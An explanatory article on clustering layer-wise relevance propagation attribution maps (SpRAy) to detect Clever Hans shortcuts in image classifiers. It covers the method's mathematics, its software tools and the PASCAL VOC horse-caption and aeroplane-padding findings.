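# Using clusters of attribution maps to form and test hypotheses about what an image classifier relies on

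## Why study many attribution maps at once

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "horse", "ship" or "pneumonia". Most today are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of example images. Engineers therefore do not write the rule that links pixels to labels, and it is very hard to read that rule from the weights.

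Clustering attribution maps is one way to find out what a classifier responds to. An investigator computes a map for each of many images, showing which parts of the image contributed to the output. An algorithm then groups similar maps. The investigator looks at each group, guesses which image feature explains it, and tests the guess by changing that feature in some of the images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the clustering part of this procedure as Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

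### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on test images it did not see in training. They commonly get these images by splitting one collection at random, so any peculiarity of the collection ends up in both the training and test sets.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the images correctly by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels, or position. Testing it on images with the same arrangement would not reveal which rule it used, because all three score well. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, accuracy fell to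 chance because the network had learned to go by position.

Position here is a spurious feature, or confounder, which means that it goes with the label in the data but is not what the label means. Classifiers also rely on spurious features outside toy tasks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also describe cancer detectors that picked up the staining habits of particular laboratories. They point out that the validation images, which developers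 use to choose between models, often share the training set's spurious features. A faulty model can therefore look good at every stage before deployment.

Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model reaches correct answers through a spurious feature. Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained how he did it. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present knew it. In a series with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

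Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer, but these results did not identify the cue. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up a little at the right number of taps. He then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. Pfungst could distinguish cue-reading from arithmetic by deliberately changing the situation, but not from years of correct answers under ordinary questioning. Similarly, test accuracy does not show whether a classifier relies on shape or position.

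Whether a behaviour counts as Clever Hans behaviour is partly a judgement about the task. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, observe that the line between an artefact and a harmless feature often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge of the domain. For example, some users might not mind a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them, since boats and water do go together. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, still count this as Clever Hans behaviour, because a sailing boat may also stand on a trailer.

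### What an attribution map contains

An attribution map, or heatmap, is a grid of scores showing how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to the classifier's output. SpRAy uses maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP scores, called relevance, are positive for evidence supporting the class and negative for evidence against it.

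LRP starts from the output score and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If unit *i* contributed an amount $z_{ij}$ to unit *j* in the layer above, the relevance of unit *i* is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

In the simplest version $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to *j*. The fractions that divide up any one unit's relevance add to one, so nothing goes missing between layers. Repeated down to the pixels, this yields the conservation rule: the pixel scores sum to the output,

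$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

where *f(x)* is the score of the class for image *x*.

If hidden unit A contributed 8 to an output of 10 and hidden unit B contributed 2, A receives a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 2. If A drew on pixels 1 and 2 in the ratio three to one, and B drew equally on pixels 2 and 3, then pixel 1 gets 6, pixel 2 gets 2 + 1 = 3, and pixel 3 gets 1. The pixel scores also total 10, so we can add up the scores in a region, such as the lower left corner, and treat the sum as that region's share of the output.

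In real networks the sum is usually approximate. Units add constants, called biases, to their inputs, and some versions of LRP add a small term to keep the denominator away from zero. Both absorb relevance, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes. Training the network with all biases set to zero is one way to avoid losing relevance to them, according to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020).

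Conservation is also not enough to determine one correct map. Bach and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose output is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The shares add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output, so nothing in an image classified as a cat could count against "cat". Whether the map is sensible therefore depends on the propagation rule, and Lapuschkin and colleagues use different rules for different models and layers. Simple gradient-based maps, known as sensitivity analysis, mark the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. They explain a change in the prediction, whereas LRP explains the prediction itself.

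### Why one map is not enough

One map can sometimes expose a fault. Samek and Müller mention a classifier whose focus on a copyright tag was visible from a single test image. But someone has to open an image that contains the spurious feature, and the feature may appear in only part of a class. The copyright tag, a source caption, appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark collection PASCAL VOC 2007, so a person who opens ten of those photographs at random has roughly an 11% chance of seeing no caption. If a feature occurs in one image in a hundred, the chance of missing it is about 90% in ten images and still more than a third in a hundred.

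Averaging the maps of a class does not help much either. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that responded to the wheelhouse in some pictures of ships and to the sails or the bow in others. The average of the ship maps is brightest at the centre of the image, roughly where photographers put ships, so it shows little about any particular picture.

The remaining option is to read the maps one by one, but PASCAL VOC 2007 has 9,963 images, and newer collections have millions. Anders and colleagues call the work tiring and say that its success depends on the examiner's perception and domain knowledge. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute where several of SpRAy's developers work, also says on its page about the method, *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, that reading maps singly "presumes a deep understanding of the data domain". There is some evidence that even careful examiners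 miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes of the benchmark by hand before clustering revealed a spurious feature that they had overlooked. This is only one case, reported by the method's own developers, but they had good reason to look closely the first time.

Other methods measure how strongly a model responds to a feature the investigator chose beforehand. These methods cover whole datasets, but Anders and colleagues object that they cannot find a feature nobody thought of. Clustering does not require choosing features in advance. It sorts thousands of maps into a few groups, and a rare pattern that an investigator would miss when looking at single images may stand out as its own group.

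By studying many attribution maps at once, the investigator hopes to find a decision strategy. This is a way of reaching a class that the model uses for a recognisable subset of images, such as responding to the caption in the corner. A model can have several strategies for one class. For example, it may identify some horses by their outline and others by the caption, with equally high scores for both.

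### Bright regions, similar maps and reliance

The statements "the map is bright here", "these maps look alike" and "the model relies on feature F" need different evidence, but people who work with attribution maps move easily between them.

A bright region in an attribution map shows where one method assigned relevance for one output on one image, but not which property of that region the network uses. Suppose that the stars and moons are white on a black background, with black stored as zero. Under the simplest LRP rule, a pixel of value zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. All the relevance therefore falls on the star, whether the network relies on shape, size or position. Samek and Müller acknowledge that heatmaps in general pick out pixels without connecting them to objects or concepts, and that people have to make this connection, which "can be difficult and erroneous".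 Some dependencies are hardly tied to a location at all. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) names sensitivity to geometric transformations as a kind of spurious behaviour that attribution methods can miss.

Whether attribution maps look alike depends on which maps are compared and how similarity is measured. Maps can look alike because the images share a layout, even if the model responds to different things in the same spot. They can also differ when the model responds to the same feature, such as a caption whose position differs between upright and wide photographs. Samek and Müller write that each cluster represents a particular prediction strategy of the model, but it is safer to treat this as a hypothesis about each cluster.

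"The model relies on feature F" means that changing F, while holding the rest of the image fixed, changes the model's output. In symbols, *f(x)* differs from *f(x′)*, where *x′* is the image *x* with only F altered. For a cluster, the claim is that the output changes by enough to matter in most of its images. Of the three statements, only this one concerns altered images, so maps of unaltered images alone cannot establish it.

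A region can be bright in an attribution map even if erasing it alone would not change the output. For example, if a unit's output cannot exceed 1 and a horse and a caption each send it a signal of 1, LRP credits each with half the output, so both regions are bright. But erasing only one of them leaves the output at 1, because the other's signal is still enough to produce it. Conversely, a black pixel may have no relevance even though painting it white would change the output considerably.

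Changing the image can yield a firm result even when nobody knows what the model uses. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, describes an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and some COVID-19 classifiers performed no worse. Those models evidently did not need the lungs to do well on that dataset. Finding out what they used instead requires proposing a specific feature and running another test.

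### From maps to a test

The route from a pile of images to a tested claim has five steps. In the basic procedure the work divides as follows.

| Step | Who does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a map for each image | Computer | A grid of relevance scores per image |
| Group similar maps | Computer, with settings that a person chooses | A few clusters of images |
| Name the feature behind a cluster | Person | A guess, such as "the caption in the corner" |
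| Derive a prediction | Person | "Without the caption, the horse score will fall" |
| Change the images and measure the output | Person designs the change, computer runs the model | A result that fits the prediction or contradicts it |

SpRAy is only partly automated. The algorithm groups the maps, and people then look at the groups and write descriptions such as "detect a horse and rider". Lapuschkin and colleagues write at one point that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", but elsewhere in the same article they call the procedure semi-automated and describe its last step as a user inspecting the clusters. Anders and colleagues, who extended the method to larger datasets, say that the original version still involved a considerable amount of manual analysis.

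Naming the feature depends more on the viewer than any other step does. Lapuschkin and colleagues maintain that explanations can help detect erratic behaviour even when the viewer is not a domain expert and cannot make sense of them. This is easy to believe for captions on horse photographs, because anyone can recognise a caption and see that it has nothing to do with horses. Tissue slides are a harder case, because a lay viewer may notice that one cluster's maps differ from the rest but be unable to tell whether the bright areas show a sign of cancer or an effect of how the slides were stained.

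## How attribution maps are grouped into clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues built SpRAy on spectral clustering, a standard method that links similar items in a graph and then finds groups using the eigenvectors of a matrix made from that graph. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The investigator computes the attribution maps, shrinks them to a common size, clusters them, and uses the eigenvalues to judge how many groups there are. The investigator can also plot the result in two dimensions.

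### Computing and shrinking the maps

Investigators usually cluster the maps of one class at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed each class of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set separately because they were looking for different ways the classifier reached the same label. If they had clustered the maps of horses and ships together, the clusters might have mostly reproduced the labels.

The investigator also has to choose which output the maps explain. If a classifier mistakes a horse for a cow, the map for "horse" shows the evidence for and against the right answer, and the map for "cow" shows what led to the mistake. Mixing the two kinds of map could produce clusters that reflect which output was explained rather than the model's strategies.

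Photographs differ in size and shape, but clustering requires lists of numbers of equal length. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore divided each map into a 20 × 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell, which is called sum pooling. On a map of 480 × 360 pixels, each cell covers 24 × 18 pixels. The 400 cell scores have the same total as the pixel scores, so their sum is just as close to the classifier's output. However, positive and negative relevance can cancel within a cell, so a cell containing +3 and −3 gets the same score as one with no relevance.

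Shrinking the maps makes the analysis faster and, according to Lapuschkin and colleagues, more robust. One likely reason is that shifting a caption a few pixels to the left changes many pixel scores but often leaves the caption in the same cell. They report qualitatively similar results with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50. This suggests that the choice of grid size matters little for their dataset, where the informative patterns were in places such as corners and borders, but it may matter more for smaller features. In a 5 × 5 grid, each cell is a fifth of the image wide, so a small mark beside an animal would probably share a cell with part of the animal.

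### Linking similar maps in a graph

Each map is now a list of 400 numbers, $s_i$. The distance between two maps is the ordinary Euclidean distance $\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert$: subtract them cell by cell, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. SpRAy then links each map to the *k* maps closest to it:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } s_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

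This relation can be one-sided. An unusual map always has *k* nearest neighbours, but those maps may all have closer neighbours of their own. SpRAy makes the links mutual by keeping the larger of the two values:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow \max(w_{ij}, w_{ji})$$

Two maps are therefore linked in the graph if either is on the other's list. The table of these links is the affinity matrix *W*. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) also describes a stricter graph that links two items only if each is on the other's list.

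SpRAy's looser rule links every map to at least *k* others, so a group can be completely separate from the rest only if it contains at least *k* + 1 maps. With *k* = 6, the maps for a spurious feature that occurs in three images cannot form a separate group, however distinctive they are.

Lapuschkin and colleagues set the number of neighbours, *k*, to the logarithm of the number of maps. *The Spectral Clustering Algorithm*, an online text, notes that people use both the natural logarithm and the logarithm to base 10. For a class of 300 images, the first gives about 6 neighbours and the second gives 2 or 3. The difference can matter, since the same text describes the results of spectral clustering as highly sensitive to how one builds the graph. A small *k* can split one strategy into fragments, and a large *k* can merge separate strategies.

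The links above are all equally strong. A common alternative, which Delzer and Bender describe for SpRAy, gives closer maps a stronger link by using a Gaussian kernel:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two maps, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. It never reaches zero, so if every pair of maps is linked this way, no group is completely separate. Delzer and Bender avoid this by applying the kernel only to nearest neighbours and setting all other similarities to zero.

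Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried using the distances between neighbours as link strengths, and found only small differences in the eigenvalues. If they used the distances directly, the *least* similar neighbours had the strongest links. The small differences suggest that the results depended on which maps were neighbours, but not on how strong the links were.

### Six maps in two triangles

Suppose a class has only six images. Maps 1, 2 and 3 are bright on the animal, and maps 4, 5 and 6 are bright on a caption. With *k* = 2, each map's nearest neighbours are the other two maps in its group, so the graph is two separate triangles.

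The next step is to count the links of each map, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, and put these counts on the diagonal of a matrix *D* that is zero everywhere else. Subtracting the affinity matrix gives the graph Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

For the two triangles, the eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. To see why, give each map *i* any number $f_i$. Von Luxburg shows that

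$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences between the values of linked maps. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, this sum must be zero, so linked maps must have the same value. All the maps in a triangle then share one value, but the two triangles can have different values because no link joins them. These two values can be chosen independently, so there are two zero eigenvalues.

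Now suppose that map 4 is a little unusual, perhaps because the classifier also responded to part of the animal, and its two nearest neighbours are maps 3 and 5. Map 3 does not have map 4 on its list, but the symmetric rule links them anyway. It also keeps the link between maps 4 and 6, because map 6 still has map 4 on its list. The triangles remain intact, with one link between them:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

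The eigenvalues are now 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, because a path of links connects every pair of maps. The second is still small, because values that differ between the triangles need to change across only one link. The jump from 0.44 to 3 is the eigengap, and the two eigenvalues before it indicate two clusters.

Adding links between the triangles makes the groups overlap more. In the rows below with two and three links, each link joins a different pair of maps. With nine links, every map is linked to every other.

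| Links between triangles | Eigenvalues of *L* | Gap after the first | Gap after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 0.44 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |

Each added link shrinks the gap after the second eigenvalue and widens the gap after the first. With three links, the first gap is already larger than the second, although the triangles are still there. With nine links, there is only one group, and the only gap comes after the first eigenvalue.

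### Reading the eigengap in real data

Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a larger example adapted from von Luxburg. They drew numbers from four bell-shaped distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four groups did not overlap, and the first four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4, these eigenvalues were no longer all zero, but a clear gap still separated the fourth from the fifth. At 0.8, the groups overlapped so much that the eigenvalues no longer indicated the number of groups.

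Real maps rarely fall into completely separate groups, so an investigator looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, and has to judge how large the jump must be. A model that uses several strategies may also produce no clear jump. For example, if a classifier responds to both the horse and the caption, in proportions that vary smoothly from image to image, the maps may form one continuous cloud.

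For their actual analysis, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced *L* with a normalised version that takes account of how many links each map has:

$$(L_{\text{sym}})_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

This divides each entry of *L* by the square root of the product of the two maps' link counts. Delzer and Bender use a closely related form, $I - D^{-1}S$, where *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and *S* is the matrix of similarities. Both forms have the same eigenvalues for the same graph. In the example with one link between the triangles, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63, so the largest gap again follows the second. Doubling the strength of every link would double the eigenvalues of *L* but would not change the normalised ones, which always lie between 0 and 2. This helps when comparing classes with different numbers of images, as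 Lapuschkin and colleagues did to decide which classes to look at first.

### Assigning each map to a cluster

The eigenvalues suggest how many clusters there are, and the eigenvectors show which maps belong to them. In the example with one link, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.44 is, up to scaling,

$$(1,\ 1,\ 0.56,\ -0.56,\ -1,\ -1)$$

The first three maps have positive values and the last three have negative ones, so splitting the list by sign recovers the two triangles. Maps 3 and 4, which the extra link joins, have the values closest to zero.

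Separating more clusters takes more than one eigenvector. The usual procedure, as von Luxburg describes it, uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a table. Each row then describes one map by a handful of numbers instead of 400. These rows form the spectral embedding, in which maps that share many links tend to have similar coordinates.

An ordinary clustering method, most commonly k-means, then groups the rows. K-means starts with *k* centres, where *k* is the chosen number of clusters, not the number of neighbours in the graph. It assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. One standard version of the procedure for $L_{\text{sym}}$ scales every row to length one before clustering. Without the scaling, maps in the same cluster could have different coordinates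 just because some have more links than others.

### Drawing the maps as points

Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted each map as a point on a plane using t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE). This method turns the distances between maps into probabilities of being neighbours, does the same for the points on the plane, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Its perplexity, which they set to 7, controls roughly how many neighbours count for each map. They computed the distances between maps from the affinity matrix $W$ as $1/(W + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, linked maps are about 1 apart and unlinked maps are 100 apart.

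The t-SNE picture is only a visual aid. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but the size of a group of points and its distance from other groups mean little. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that this step is not strictly part of the analysis. They also observe that the groups in their pictures match the clusters well, but this is weak confirmation because the pictures and the clusters come from the same graph. If the graph's links reflect a quirk of the preprocessing, both will show it.

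### Why cluster the maps and not the images

Applying the same procedure to the photographs themselves would group them by appearance, for example green meadows in one cluster and sandy arenas in another, whether or not the classifier uses the background. Two photographs with the same caption but different scenes would still be far apart, because the caption might cover only 4 of 400 cells. But if the caption accounts for half of the classifier's output, those 4 cells hold half the relevance in both attribution maps, so the maps will be much closer together than the photographs.

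Clusters of images also cannot distinguish between two models, since the images are the same for both. The models' attribution maps can differ. For horse photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues found separate clusters in one classifier's maps, but not in another's or in the photographs themselves.

They saw a related difference in a neural network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. They recorded about 95 seconds of play and clustered both the game screens and the maps for the network's chosen actions. The screens had many eigenvalues close to zero and split into many small clusters, mostly of screens from the same short stretch of play. The maps had only two eigenvalues close to zero, followed by two large gaps. The main clusters of maps corresponded to phases of play, such as an early phase with the wall mostly intact and a late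 phase with the ball above it.

Clustering the images themselves is useful as a comparison. If a group of maps also appears as a group of images, the maps may be similar because the images share a layout, such as an aeroplane against clear sky, rather than because the classifier uses a separate strategy for them. A group that appears only in the maps is more likely to reflect something about the model, although it can also come from the attribution method.

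### How the settings change the clusters

SpRAy can also cluster maps made by methods other than LRP. Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)* documents another implementation, which accepts maps from any source, and gives GradCAM as an example. GradCAM builds its map from one of the network's inner layers, whose grid may be as coarse as 7 × 7. A caption and the hooves just above it could then merge into a single bright patch that no later step can separate. Clustering sensitivity maps would instead group images by where small changes alter the output most.

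Even within LRP, the propagation rule affects the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to use different rules for their two classifiers. The older classifier summarises small patches of the image, and one of its rules spread relevance evenly over each patch, which made the maps coarser. Some of the difference between the two models' clusters could therefore come from the rules.

The scale of the maps also affects how they are grouped. LRP scores sum to the model's output, so the scores for an image with an output of 20 have twice the total of those for an image with an output of 10. Two maps with the same pattern can therefore be far apart in Euclidean distance. Dividing each map by its total solves this if the totals are positive and not close to zero. Cosine similarity also solves it by comparing the patterns and ignoring their overall size, and Critical Data recommends starting with it.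 The drawback of both methods is that a faint pattern from an image with a low output counts as much as a strong one.

The position of objects probably affects what the method can find more than anything else. Suppose each map has a total relevance of 1, all in one cell. Two maps with the same bright cell have a distance of 0. If the cells differ, the distance is $\sqrt{2}$, whether they are side by side or at opposite corners. A caption that is always in the lower left corner therefore produces a tight cluster, while a horse that may stand anywhere produces scattered maps, even if the model recognises it in the same way each time. SpRAy is therefore good at finding captions, borders and other features with a fixed position, but poor at finding a small mark that moves around. Critical Data advises against using it when maps are poorly aligned or very noisy, and also when there are few images,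 because spectral clustering then becomes unstable.

Larger grid cells help only with small shifts. Cropping or rotating the images so that the objects line up can help more, as can clustering attributions from inner layers of the network, which need not depend on position in the image. The graph can also sometimes group maps of a feature that shifts between images. If the feature appears in many partly overlapping positions, each map links to the next, and the whole chain may form one cluster even though the maps at its two ends don't overlap.

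The number of eigenvectors kept determines how much detail the final clustering method receives. Different groups can end up with nearly the same coordinates if there are too few, while any beyond the number needed mostly describe variation within groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues write of clustering on "the N eigenvectors", as many as there are maps, but keeping all of them with equal weight would erase the clusters because every pair of maps would be exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Analysts usually choose the number using the eigengap or by trying several values.

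The final clustering method also affects the result. k-means always returns the number of clusters requested and assigns every map to one of them, including maps that resemble no others. If an investigator asks for three clusters in the example with one link, using the first two eigenvectors, k-means will typically put map 3 or map 4 in its own cluster, although the graph contains no evidence of a third strategy.

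DBSCAN instead groups points that lie close together and treats isolated points as noise. The investigator chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours rather than the number of clusters. HDBSCAN, a later extension, does not need a fixed radius, so it works better when some clusters are denser than others. Its minimum cluster size matters a great deal in a search for spurious features because, if the minimum is 20, a caption that appears in 12 images will be treated as noise or merged into a larger cluster.

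Delzer and Bender tried all three methods, as well as agglomerative clustering, which starts with single items and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They also varied the layer of the network, the number of eigenvalues and the preprocessing. For some datasets they found acceptable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have done the same. An investigator who keeps changing the settings until the clusters look sensible may be selecting clusters that fit their expectations. Investigators can reduce this risk by giving more weight to groups that appear under several settings and by reporting how many settings they tried.

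### The software and what an analyst sees

Existing software can now do most of this. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three free tools: Zennit computes the maps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results.

Zennit works with PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Good LRP maps usually need different propagation rules in different layers, and Zennit assigns these rules automatically according to each layer's type and position. For example, one ready-made set of rules includes one for the first convolutional layer that accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Zennit can also temporarily merge certain layers with their neighbours when the usual rules would not work on them separately.

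In CoRelAy, the analyst builds a chain of steps, such as computing the spectral embedding, clustering it and drawing a t-SNE plot. The published example keeps eight eigenvalues and runs k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 19. CoRelAy can store intermediate results, so the analyst can change the last step without repeating the earlier ones. Checking whether a cluster persists under different settings therefore takes fairly little computation. According to Anders and colleagues, a single machine is generally enough for the clustering, even for a collection as large as ImageNet, which has more than a million images.

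ViRelAy opens in a web browser. The analyst picks a dataset from the tabs at the top, then a class, a clustering and a type of picture from menus. The centre of the screen shows one point per image, coloured by cluster. The right side shows a plot of the eigenvalues, where the analyst can look for a gap, and a list of clusters with the number of images in each. Selecting a cluster or a group of points shows some of its images along the bottom.

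These images can appear as ordinary photographs, heatmaps, or heatmaps laid over a grey version of the photograph. Anders and colleagues recommend the overlay for coarse maps because it shows which part of the image a bright patch belongs to. Detailed maps are easier to see on their own.

An analyst typically starts with the plot of points. Anders and colleagues suggest looking for small islands away from the main cloud, since these may come from a strategy that the model uses for only a few images. The analyst selects an island, looks for something its photographs share, and then switches to the overlay to check whether the relevance falls on that feature. Delzer and Bender also used ViRelAy to label clusters by hand when needed.

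Critical Data's program does some of this screening automatically. For each cluster, it reports the size, the purity, an average map and how concentrated the relevance is. It also flags suspicious clusters, and Critical Data suggests checking small, pure clusters with very localised relevance. These flags are rules of thumb, so someone still has to look at the images. For example, a classifier that correctly recognises a rare breed of horse by its head could also produce a small cluster with localised relevance. ViRelAy can save a selection as a file or a link, so an analyst who cannot tell what the images have in common can send the cluster to someone who knows the subject.

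## From clusters to findings: horses, aeroplanes and ImageNet

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on two classifiers that recognise the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older method that compares small patches of an image with a stock of typical patches, summarises the comparison as a long list of numbers, and scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs.

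They tested both models on the same photographs and measured average precision. For this measure, the photographs are ranked by their score for a class, and average precision is 100% if every photograph that contains the class ranks above all the others.

| Class | Fisher-vector classifier (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
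| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The neural network was better overall, but the two models were almost equal on horses. With hindsight, the Fisher-vector classifier's score for horses looks odd, because it is 20 points above its score for any other animal in the table. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two models, birds, dogs and sheep stood out, because the Fisher-vector classifier did much worse on them than the network. Horses, boats and aeroplanes did not stand out, although the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings in all three.

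### Four clusters of horse maps

The researchers already knew about the caption when they clustered the horse maps. They had compared the two models' maps by hand for a 2016 paper and noticed that the Fisher-vector classifier's maps were often brightest in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a source caption. They looked through the photographs and found that the captioned images, a fifth of the horse images, came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Even the average map for the class was bright in that corner, because the caption is always in roughly the same place.

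The clustering therefore recovered a known feature. For the Fisher-vector classifier, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and Lapuschkin and colleagues described four clusters:

- maps that were bright on a horse and its rider
- maps that were bright on the caption in portrait photographs
- maps that were bright on the caption in landscape photographs
- maps that were bright on wooden hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions.

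The two caption clusters stood apart from the main cloud of maps, which apparently contained the other two clusters. The main cloud can count as one group or two, which may be why there was a gap after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. Neither the neural network's maps nor the photographs themselves formed separate clusters, and in both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue.

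Two of the four clusters come from the same feature, the caption. They are probably separate because shrinking every map to a 20 × 20 grid squeezes portrait and landscape photographs differently, so the caption ends up in different cells. An investigator who counted clusters would conclude that the model had four strategies, though it is more natural to say it had three.

The algorithm had no information about captions, but the people who named the clusters knew about them, which must have made the naming easier. Someone who had never heard of the caption would probably still have found it. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, from lowest to highest, and the horse class came first for the Fisher-vector classifier, so a newcomer would have examined it first.

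The boat class came second, with a noticeable jump in the eigenvalue between it and the third class. In the boat maps, the relevance was on the water around and below the boats, while the boats often counted as evidence against "boat". The researchers had also seen this by hand. A photograph of a shipwreck on land produced strong evidence against "boat", and the classifier chose "aeroplane". For the neural network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

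Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models differed. The Fisher-vector classifier computes separate numbers for the whole image, three strips and four quarters, so it can easily learn that a pattern in the lower left quarter indicates a horse. The neural network was trained on many more animals in ImageNet before it was trained on PASCAL photographs. ImageNet's labels include zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had features that responded to the animal and could rely less on the caption.

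### Removing and pasting the caption

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to test whether the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the caption. When they erased the caption from a horse photograph that the classifier had recognised, it no longer recognised a horse. The bright patch in the corner of the map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. Erasing the caption hardly changed the neural network's output.

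They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher-vector classifier correctly did not label as a horse. When they pasted the caption onto it, the classifier labelled it as a horse. Erasing a caption could lower the score because the retouching damages the picture in some other way. Adding the caption rules out that explanation, because such damage would not make the classifier label a car as a horse.

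The edits cover only selected pictures, so they do not show what share of captioned horses the classifier would miss without the caption. A comparison across the test set also suggests that the Fisher-vector classifier relies on the caption. It found a considerably larger share of the horses with a caption than without one, while the caption made little difference to the neural network. The hurdle cluster is harder to check this way because jumping horses also differ from other horses in their pose.

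### The padding around the aeroplanes

The aeroplane result was new; the researchers had overlooked it when they inspected the maps by hand. It concerns the neural network, whose decisions had seemed more sensible than the other model's.

The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane maps had large gaps between several of the smallest values, which was unusual for this model. In the t-SNE picture, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a small group of maps with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image, all from photographs of aeroplanes against a blue sky. Photographs of aeroplanes in the sky also formed a cluster when the researchers grouped the images instead of the maps, so the photographs alone would have suggested that the model was responding to the sky in general. The maps showed that the relevance was concentrated along those two edges.

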